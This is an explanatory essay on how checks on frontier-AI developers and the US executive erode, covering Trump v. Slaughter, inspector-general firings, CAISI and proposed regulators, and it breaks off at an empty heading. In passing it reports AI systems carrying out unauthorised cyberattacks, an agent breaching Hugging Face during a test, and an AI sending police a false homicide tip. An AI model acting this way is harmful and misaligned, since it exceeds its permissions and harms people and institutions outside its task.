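# Checks on those who control frontier AI: how they can be eroded, suspended or locked out, and what makes the loss reversible

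## Who controls frontier AI, and what can check them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, called developers, train these systems. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their leaders decide what to build and who may use it. Heads of government can buy the systems, restrict them or pressure the developers. Legislatures, courts, regulators, company boards and ordinary employees can limit both groups, but how far depends on rules that people in power can often change. How such limits work, how they fail and whether anyone can restore them are old questions in constitutional and company law. Frontier AI has made these questions pressing again because of the power it gives the people who control it.

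According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the models of December 2026 solve complex, multistep problems on their own, write internal code and have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that Claude models it had not released had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that alarm among cryptographers led to an emergency review group. Because the models were unreleased, people outside Anthropic relied on the company's disclosure to learn what they could do.

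### Three kinds of control

A controller is a person or small group, in a company or government, with the power to decide how to build or use a frontier AI system. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to stage a coup with AI are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They are also the obvious controllers when no one is attempting a coup.

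Company leaders and owners choose what to train, when to release it and when to wait. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its makers intend) (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic itself decided to delay and chose how long to wait. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes choices without political accountability, and that nobody elected Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, to decide how much harm the public should put up with.

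A head of government and the security officials under them can control frontier AI without owning any. *Locked Down* (Leicht, August 2026) described American officials restricting the strongest models to trusted partners and moving AI policy from technology entrepreneurs towards the intelligence agencies. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), developers already let those agencies screen models before release, though only by voluntary agreement. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) predicts that AI will strengthen the American executive against Congress and the courts unless policy counteracts it. One person heads the executive, while Congress has to reach agreement among hundreds. The paper warns that the old limits on the executive assumed a different technology, though it doesn't treat a stronger executive as bad in itself.

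Company leaders and heads of government can also act together, and then each loses a reason to restrain the other. The pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes through a company leader alone add up to about 8%. These are gut estimates that nonplus combined with a simple model, with wide ranges, so the figures deserve little weight. The reasoning deserves more. A company leader who wants that much power faces an obstacle at home, nonplus argues, because the government there can notice the company's growing strength and is able to step in. If the government is a partner, that obstacle is gone, and an alliance between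 a democratic head of government and a leading developer is one of the two largest routes in the forecast. (The other is an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI.)

Such an alliance can form without a plot. Sharma and Monalisa observe in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that governments increasingly use systems built by private companies to classify, predict and coerce. Amodei told CBS in September that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could (quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*).

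Concentrated control is not a disaster on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain both how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Concentrated control can also worry people who don't fear a machine takeover. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that fear is overblown, but TVW quoted him calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger.

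### The four working parts of a check

A check is a person, body or rule that can stop or punish a controller's conduct without the controller's consent. It needs information about that conduct, authority to act on that information, independence from the controller, and a sanction that arrives in time to make a difference.

Suppose a developer's charter gives a three-member safety committee the final word on every release. The chief executive wants to publish a model that broke into another company's servers during testing. The committee reads the test logs and blocks the release that afternoon. Now change one thing at a time:

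- The logs go to the chief executive's office first, and the summary that reaches the committee omits the break-in. The committee approves the release.
- The committee sees everything but may only advise. The chief executive thanks it and goes ahead.
- The chief executive can replace committee members, and does so the night before the vote.
- The committee votes no, but its veto takes effect after thirty days. By then thousands of strangers have downloaded the model.

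Each time the other parts are in perfect order, and each time the model goes out.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly breaks control into parts. It defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, an entity in control needs a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, plus enough capacity and reaction time to deal with obstacles. The goals of its subsystems must also fit those of the whole. Independence corresponds to that last requirement, because an overseer whose job depends on the controller will tend to pursue the controller's goals, however good the sensing is.

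By this standard, the main American arrangement of 2026 does poorly. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that relies largely on internal and external safety audits. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, pointed out that the accord puts the companies' own boards in charge of the audits, with no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Within weeks, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, Trump's Super Intelligence Force declared that notifying the government of such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, called this a striking assertion of federal authority, but they mentioned no penalty for a developer that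 fails to report an incident.

Getting all four parts into one law is difficult. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, developers would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill therefore provides authority and a sanction with some force, but its provision for information has a gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explained that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform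 for sharing AI models. That breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so on a plain reading the bill would not have required OpenAI to report it.

Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, comes closer. Evaluators with "employee-like access" would supply information, and a government power to block unsafe models would supply authority. A possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new model to help build its successor would leave time for a sanction to take effect. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't. That is a fair objection to any check that requires expensive paperwork, but it bears more on which companies the rules should cover than on whether the largest developers should face any. Congress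 had settled little by early December. The Associated Press found no agreement even on whether federal restrictions should preempt (displace) state ones.

### The main checks

The table describes the United States except where noted. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes that checks and balances depend on a structure of government that can distribute power. In an autocracy, many of the table's rows would be empty.

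| Check | Whom it binds | What it can do | Who can remove or override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Government and companies | Pass laws, grant or refuse money, summon witnesses | Voters; a president's veto, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it; courts that strike laws down |
| Courts | Government and companies | Order someone to act or to stop, award damages | Higher courts; legislators who change the law; officials who disobey |
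| Regulators | Companies | Make rules, investigate, fine | Legislators; courts; the president, where the law allows dismissal |
| Inspectors general (watchdogs inside federal agencies) | Federal agencies and their officials | Audit, investigate and report, but not punish | The president, who can dismiss many of them |
| States | Companies that do business there | Pass and enforce their own laws | Congress, by preemption; courts |
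| Elections | Legislators, heads of government, elected state officials | Replace them on a fixed date | Nobody lawfully, though officials who set the rules can tilt them |
| Foreign regulators | Companies that sell in their market | Demand information, fine, shut a product out | Their own governments, sometimes under pressure from the developer's; a company that leaves the market |
| Company board | The chief executive and other managers | Dismiss them, block decisions | Whoever appoints the directors, usually shareholders |
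| Trust with rights over a company | The board | Choose some of the directors | Whoever may amend the founding documents |
| State attorneys general | Companies and charities | Sue, demand records, supervise charitable assets | State voters; courts; Congress, by preempting the laws they enforce |
| Auditors | Companies that admit them | Inspect and report | The company, if it picks and pays them |
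| Staff | Company leaders and officials | Refuse, warn, leak, resign | Managers who dismiss them or give the work to machines |

Somebody can overrule or remove every check in the table except elections. That is as it should be, because a judge whom nobody could overrule or remove would also hold unchecked power. But a check is weaker when the party it constrains (second column) is also the party that can overrule or remove it (last column). A president who can dismiss the inspectors general is partly choosing who investigates the president's own administration, and a company that pays its auditor is partly choosing who examines the company.

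Someone who appears nowhere in the row can also override a decision. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 as directors reportedly prepared to remove him. Five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but by 23 November it had reversed itself. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors in the interim to reinstate him. Neither had a board seat or a formal vote. The directors were able to act against their chief executive, but they then gave way to a head of government.

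Elections are harder to pressure in this way, but they are slow, and voters cannot remove the head of a developer. In the November midterms Democrats won majorities in both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry, but they could not issue subpoenas as chairs until January. The party also gained the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which may matter sooner for the companies because a state attorney general can sue without waiting for Congress.

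Checks inside companies vary. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has a board committee that governs safety and security practices across the whole company, according to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sits on the committee. Staff have no such formal power, but they often learn of problems first. Axios reported in November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be safely released. A regulator would want to know this but had no sure way of finding out.

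### Ways to lose a check

A check erodes when it remains in law but loses information, independence, staff, money or force. An inspector general's office, for example, still exists in law when it has no inspector general and only half its investigators. O'Keefe and colleagues see long-term trends in American government that amount to a "slow but steady erosion" of the checks between its branches. In 1788 James Madison worried about "parchment barriers", limits backed only by their text. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball of OpenAI applies the phrase to an age in which rulers may need fewer people's cooperation.

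In a suspension, someone sets a check aside for a stated period or reason, usually an emergency. The check is supposed to be restored, and it matters a lot who decides when.

Lockout stops those who could impose or use a check from doing so, sometimes before the check exists. If Congress forbids the states to regulate AI, it locks out even state legislators who have not yet passed any AI laws, and there is no dismissed official or repealed statute as evidence of the loss.

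Entrenchment makes a rule, an office or a holder of power harder to change or remove through ordinary politics. It can protect a check. American federal judges, for example, keep their posts for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, which is a large part of why they can rule against a president who wants them gone. Entrenchment can also keep a check from being created. If a constitutional amendment barred all regulation of AI, a later majority that wanted to regulate it would need a second amendment.

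Lock-in is a state of affairs so stable that it is very unlikely ever to be reversed. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call this "structural entrenchment", meaning a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Ordinary entrenchment is weaker, because people with enough votes or patience can still undo it.

Where a given loss falls on that scale is a matter of judgement. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development: four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. It rates AI companies' influence over politics as reversible, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because software is easy to copy and nobody could verify that every copy was gone. Barnett works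 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would go catastrophically wrong if built with current methods, and another analyst might sort the fifteen differently. Even if legislators won back a power they had lost to company lobbying, they could be too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

### Two meanings of "constitution"

A legal constitution binds the people who hold power. They can't rewrite it alone, and where courts are independent, judges can hold them to it. Anthropic also uses the word "constitution" for its own document describing the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, once convened around 1,000 Americans to help update it, but Obsolete, a publication hostile to attempts to build human-level AI, objects that the company alone decides whether and how to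 use such input. Amodei has suggested that representative governments might have a say in the document, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislating is so slow.

A document of this kind may well change what a model refuses to do, and that could matter a great deal. But it does not bind Anthropic's leaders as a legal constitution binds a president. Anthropic writes the document and can revise it, so it is not an independent check on the company, whatever commitments it contains.

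## How can a government weaken its own overseers within the law?

Government overseers, unlike Anthropic's document, are backed by statute, so an elected leader who finds them a nuisance has to weaken them by legal or borderline-legal means. This has become a common way for democracies to decay since the Cold War, and scholars have given it several names, each of which points to a different warning sign.

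In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), Nancy Bermeo describes "executive aggrandizement", in which a sitting elected executive weakens the checks on its power one by one, through changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge what it wants. She found that classic coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer, while this slower method had persisted or spread. A parliament, a court or a referendum often approves the changes, so opponents struggle to say exactly what was illegal.

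David Landau's *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013) covers leaders who amend or replace a constitution to make a state significantly less democratic. Ozan Varol's *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015) examines how governments use ordinary laws against their critics, such as libel and tax laws of the kind that respectable democracies also have. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) describes leaders who win an election and then use the mandate to dismantle, by law, the constitutional system they inherited. Her main case is Hungary. Her earlier article, *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* (2013), explains why outsiders find this so hard to criticise. A government can defend each new rule by pointing to a healthy democracy that has the same one, even though the rules do their damage in combination.

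Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg's *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (2018) focuses more on the result than on the method. It defines constitutional retrogression as incremental but ultimately substantial decay in competitive elections, rights of speech and association, and the rule of law in courts and administration, all at the same time. They think the US Constitution protects well against sudden collapse but poorly against retrogression.

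Suppose a president dismisses a dozen internal watchdogs in one night. Bermeo would count the dismissals as a step in executive aggrandizement if they leave the executive less constrained. Landau's concept doesn't apply, because the constitution's text hasn't changed. Varol would ask whether the president was using a lawful power as cover, and Scheppele would ask whether the dismissals were part of a series. Huq and Ginsburg would have to look at elections and speech as well before calling it retrogression.

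A single act against an overseer rarely shows whether a government is undermining democracy, because reformers can take the same steps. Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a trade commissioner over policy in 1933 and tried to enlarge the Supreme Court in 1937. Yet American elections stayed competitive, his party lost seats in 1938, and the Court kept its nine justices. Counting every such step as a loss of democracy will raise false alarms, but by the time there is proof, the people who could have objected may already be gone.

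### Seven techniques

An emergency can excuse several of these steps at once, but a government can take all of them on an ordinary working day.

The simplest way is to dismiss them. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing changing priorities. A president can dismiss inspectors general without showing misconduct, but a 2022 law requires 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons for each case. Trump gave neither. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025, in *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had plainly broken the law. She refused to reinstate them, however, because he could have sent the notice, waited 30 days and dismissed them again. Congress had required the notice to give itself time to object. On this reasoning, a president who skips it can remove inspectors general a month sooner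 and risks little more than back pay.

A government can also stop a board from acting by leaving it with too few members for a quorum, the minimum number who must take part for a decision to count. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how American counterterrorism programmes treat people's privacy, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025, with one seat already empty, Trump dismissed the three Democrats. One Republican remained, and the board could no longer adopt a report or open a new inquiry. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Their case was difficult because the board's statute doesn't expressly limit dismissal. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May 2025, reasoning that the board can't oversee the executive if the president can dismiss its members at will. The federal appeals court in Washington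 suspended his order in July and later decided the appeal for the government.

A government can weaken its overseers more quietly by withholding money rather than repealing a law. The inspectors general share a council that trains them and runs their joint website. On 1 October 2025 the White House budget office withheld the council's funds, and the public sites of many inspectors general went offline, including pages where employees could report fraud. The office released part of the money weeks later, after Republican senators objected.

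The same office also denied information to its overseers. Congress had required it to publish online how it parcels out the money Congress grants to agencies, which lets outsiders see whether the executive is holding funds back. In March 2025 the office took the database down, arguing that it exposed sensitive deliberations. Two watchdog groups sued, Judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the database restored in July, and it was back online in August. This is the most encouraging case here. The law was specific, the plaintiffs could show what they had lost, and the remedy only required restoring a website.

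A government can weaken an overseer by appointing a loyalist to lead it, even if the office keeps its powers and staff. By law, presidents must choose inspectors general without regard to party. Trump nominated Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, as the Labor Department's inspector general, and the Senate confirmed him in December 2025. Critics expected him to go easy on the administration, but within weeks the New York Post reported that his office was investigating complaints against Trump's labor secretary. An overseer's partisan past is a reason to worry, but their conduct in office is better evidence of their independence.

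Government lawyers can limit a legal duty by defining its terms narrowly. In 2019 Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, received a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine and judged it an "urgent concern". The law requires the director of national intelligence to pass such complaints to Congress within seven days. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch in practice, advised that the term did not cover a president's conduct in diplomacy, and the acting director held the complaint back. Congress found out only because Atkinson had written to tell a committee that a complaint existed. Dozens of inspectors general protested against the opinion, and Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

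Finally, officials can decline to enforce a law or obey a court. In 2024 Congress banned app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, extended that instruction several times, and had his attorney general assure companies that they had incurred no liability. The law went unenforced for a year, until a sale closed. It is hard to find a plaintiff to challenge non-enforcement when, as here, the companies bound by the law are content with it. Some officials also openly resist court orders. In July 2025 The Washington Post counted 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration and found accusations of defiance or evasion in 57. The accusations came from plaintiffs and judges, and some concern delay more than refusal.

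### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The law on dismissals changed on 29 June 2026. Until then, many federal commissioners had for-cause protection, which meant a president could dismiss them only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, and another commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices and monopolies. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the reason given in Slaughter's dismissal letter was that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The letter did not accuse her of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, the grounds in the statute.

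Lower courts ordered her reinstatement. They had little choice, because the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection for the same commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which arose from Roosevelt's dismissal of William Humphrey. The Supreme Court then overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that Chief Justice John Roberts began from Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive power" in a president. He read this as giving one person all the power of the executive branch. On his reading, officers who wield some of that power do so on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to control them, and control requires the power to dismiss them at will. The Constitution doesn't mention dismissal, but the majority found support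 for this power in history, above all in the First Congress's 1789 debate over the design of the first executive departments. The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. The majority rejected that description because the commission makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in the name of the United States.

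Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. They argued that the Constitution's text does not address dismissal and that the Constitutional Convention never debated it. Early writers disagreed about it, and Congress has been setting up independent commissions since 1887. Given that record, the dissenters saw no justification for a rule so absolute that Congress may not negotiate exceptions to it. They also predicted "chaos" over all the questions the majority had left open.

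The Court left open whether a president may personally dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint, and what happens to the civil service. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The holding covers only FTC commissioners, but the Congressional Research Service counts dozens of boards with similar protections and thinks the president can likely now fire their members at will.

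The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is the exception. In August 2025 Trump declared one of its governors, Lisa Cook, removed for cause, citing allegations of mortgage fraud from before she took office. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court voted five to four to let her stay while her case continues. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the governors' protection and held that a governor must get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The Court reasoned that the First and Second Banks of the United States had operated free of political direction in the founding era, and that the Federal Reserve follows in their tradition.

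Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only monetary policy should escape the rule. The exception is not especially strong, either. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) pointed out that a president who documents the cause more carefully than Trump did may still dismiss a Fed governor.

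*Cook* also allows a court to keep a dismissed governor at work while her lawsuit runs, if she is likely to win and meets the other conditions for an injunction. By contrast, the Supreme Court let Trump keep Slaughter out of office before it heard her case. It did the same with Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board, reasoning that letting an officer wrongly exercise power risked more harm to the government than wrongly keeping her out risked to the officer. That comparison leaves out the people the officer was protecting, who could go fifteen months without her oversight even if she eventually wins.

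Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, raised a problem that may be long-lasting. Congress gave these agencies wide powers on the understanding that presidents would not control them, and the agencies still have those powers now that the understanding no longer holds. Congress can take the powers back only by passing a law, which a president would probably veto because it would shrink presidential power. Overriding the veto would require two-thirds of each chamber. The incoming Democratic majorities, at the sizes Lau and colleagues give, fall about 31 votes short of that in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

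### How long does a president have to wait?

Fixed terms determine how often seats on a commission fall vacant. If five members serve seven-year terms that end at even intervals, one seat falls vacant every 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 years.

A new president who can't dismiss members waits up to 1.4 years for the first vacancy, depending on where in the cycle the inauguration falls. The third vacancy comes 2.8 years after the first, so the president waits between 2.8 and 4.2 years to choose a majority. If the first vacancy comes six months after the inauguration, for example, the next two come at 1.9 and 3.3 years. If inaugurations fall at random points in the cycle, about one president in seven would finish a four-year term without choosing three members.

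With at-will removal the president can clear all five seats on the first afternoon.

Real commissions are less orderly, because members resign early or stay on until a successor arrives. Gibson Dunn notes that no more than three FTC commissioners may belong to one party, so a new president usually has two allies there already and needs fewer than three vacancies to win votes. New members also need the Senate's consent. But a president who only wants to stop a body from working doesn't need to appoint replacements, as the privacy board's case shows.

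At-will removal also helps a successor undo the capture. A president who inherits a captured commission can clear it in a day, whereas fixed terms would leave it in place for years. Gibson Dunn expects policy to become more volatile from one administration to the next, which makes planning harder for companies but also lets a new administration reverse what the last one did. That depends on the new administration having different views, and so on elections that a governing party can lose.

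### Who should control the regulators?

The case for presidential control is democratic. Voters don't elect trade commissioners, so if a commission writes a foolish rule or goes easy on a favoured firm, they can punish the president only if the president could have prevented it. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as saying that dismissal keeps officers "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". Caruso (2026), writing for a group that litigates against regulation, complains in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that the old rule produced officials who set policy, prosecuted and judged with no meaningful check on them. That overstates the problem, since courts reviewed their decisions and Congress controlled their budgets. But the worry about unelected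 regulators is legitimate, and liberals have shared it. Long before she joined the dissent in *Slaughter*, Kagan argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that closer presidential direction makes agencies more accountable and more effective, though she did not think the Constitution required it.

Defenders of independence answer that elections give voters only weak control over what a president does with an agency. Voters choose a president every four years on many issues at once, and a president in a second term won't face them again. Some decisions also tempt all politicians in the same direction, such as lowering interest rates before an election. The best evidence for independence comes from central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and did not grow noticeably more slowly. This is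 a correlation among a small group of countries, and it concerns only banks. The case for independent technology regulators rests more on arguments about the structure of government. *A President Unbound*, in the California Law Review, says the full implications of the majority's theory are unclear but expects the president to gain more unchecked power.

A regulator backed by the president may be better able to oversee a company than an independent commission, since the president can order other departments to help and can take the blame. But a regulator whom the president can dismiss is close to useless when the danger is the president's own use of a technology, or a bargain between the president and the company. Frontier AI presents both kinds of danger, and *Slaughter* leaves Congress much less room to guard against the second, at least inside the executive branch.

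### Oversight of AI inside the executive

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the small Commerce Department office that tests frontier models for the government. It never had for-cause protection, and its recent history shows how easily an administration can weaken such a body.

CAISI's director, Collin Burns, lost the post in April 2026, within days of his appointment. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. There are legitimate reasons to keep a developer's former staff from judging its models, but a government that applied this rule strictly would struggle to find anyone who understands the models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes an official as saying that everyone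 had understood the appointment as interim. The head of CAISI's parent institute took over as acting director.

By November the center still had no permanent leader, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, which uses the center's new name, describes that arrangement as informal and puts the budget at $10 million a year. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to suit the industry, though no public evidence shows that they have. But with nothing published, outsiders can't check, and Congress loses a source of technical advice that doesn't come from the companies.

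A statute would help a little, because Congress could then complain if someone closed the center. The director would still work for the commerce secretary, who works for the president. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the center into law.

The rules that the center helps to apply are just as easy to undo. Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, lasted until the first day of Trump's second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The current order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2 June 2026), sets up voluntary government access to new models. Its opening words invoke the president's own authority,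 so a president can also revoke it on that authority.

The newest body is the one closest to the president. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists its other leading members as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research. Two years earlier, Ferguson's membership would have looked odd, because the law still protected an FTC chair from being removed simply for displeasing the president. Since *Slaughter*, the president can remove him as easily as the other three.

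The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, so the deadline is 1 February 2027 if the count runs from the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that covers cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation might do. One proposal is to ask whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches.

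Clayton and Kupor have talked like regulators. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton said Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and he held developers responsible when their products break into websites. Kupor told CNBC that officials would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify and enforce. If the government did all this, it would be a stronger check on developers than the September accord.

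The Force would be no check on the president, and its second job conflicts with its first. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that Trump insisted on American primacy in AI, and that being first makes the risks easier to manage. The United States once gave a single body, the Atomic Energy Commission, the tasks of promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Congress split the commission in 1974 because too few people believed it could do both. Representative Lori Trahan has a more basic objection to the Force, which is that Congress hasn't authorised it. Without that authorisation, the Force is quick to set up but equally quick to disband, possibly before anyone has acted on its report.

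### Could Congress build an independent AI regulator?

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body should license the most powerful AI models. If Congress passed such a plan in 2027, it might create a commission of five members on staggered terms who could set safety rules, refuse a licence and fine a developer. The president could dismiss all five, because under *Slaughter* an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, as this commission would routinely do.

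A lawyer for the commission might claim the Federal Reserve's exception, but the commission would need a founding-era predecessor, and machine learning has no obvious one. The Court left open whether some work traditionally done outside the executive branch, such as that of agencies inside Congress, is exempt from the rule. A body inside Congress could study and report, but its authority to fine anyone would be doubtful.

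Congress can still set a commission's procedures. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules, which would let the Senate stall a commission by refusing to confirm members, and supermajority votes, which would give the minority party's members a veto. These rules protect against a president who wants to use a commission, but they help one who wants it to do nothing, because an empty seat or a stubborn minority can then halt its work. An AI regulator that has to approve models would therefore need a default for when it can't act. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, shows why the choice of default matters. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the National Security Agency would have 30 days, and perhaps 30 more, to examine a model before release. Developers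 would generally have to adopt its recommendations, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A president who disliked the reviews could let the deadline pass. The president also chooses who leads the agency, and Trump dismissed its director in April 2025 without a public explanation.

Others want a regulator outside the government. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that American securities brokers must join and pay for. It writes rules, examines its members and punishes them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. According to *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have all been receptive to a FINRA for frontier AI. Under one version of the plan, membership would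 be compulsory, the rules would have the force of law, and a federal agency could direct or veto the body's actions.

Morgan thinks the Constitution forbids a copy of FINRA for AI. Under the Appointments Clause, the president nominates officers of the United States and the Senate confirms them, though Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking officers. People who wield serious federal power in a continuing post are officers, whatever their employer calls itself. FINRA's staff enforce federal law but were not appointed in any of these ways, so on this view FINRA is unconstitutional and a copy for AI would be too. Morgan is an advocate for this position, and his organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, has filed a brief asking a court to adopt it.

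No court has yet accepted the whole argument, but judges have moved some way towards it. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A year later, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court let a private corporation help run a federal subsidy fund because the agency above it kept the final say. An AI body that tests models and recommends penalties for an agency to approve would probably survive a legal challenge, and one that only inspects and reports would be even more likely to. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that would have developers submit to "independent verification organizations". Such auditors look least like officers when they have no power to punish.

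Congress could also answer Morgan's objection by having a department head appoint the body's governors. It did this in 2002 when it had the SEC appoint the members of the board that oversees company auditors. In 2010 the Supreme Court allowed that board to continue but struck down its members' double layer of protection from dismissal. Governors of an AI board appointed in this way would hold office lawfully, and they would owe their jobs to a department head whom the president can dismiss rather than to the developers.

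## What do emergencies allow?

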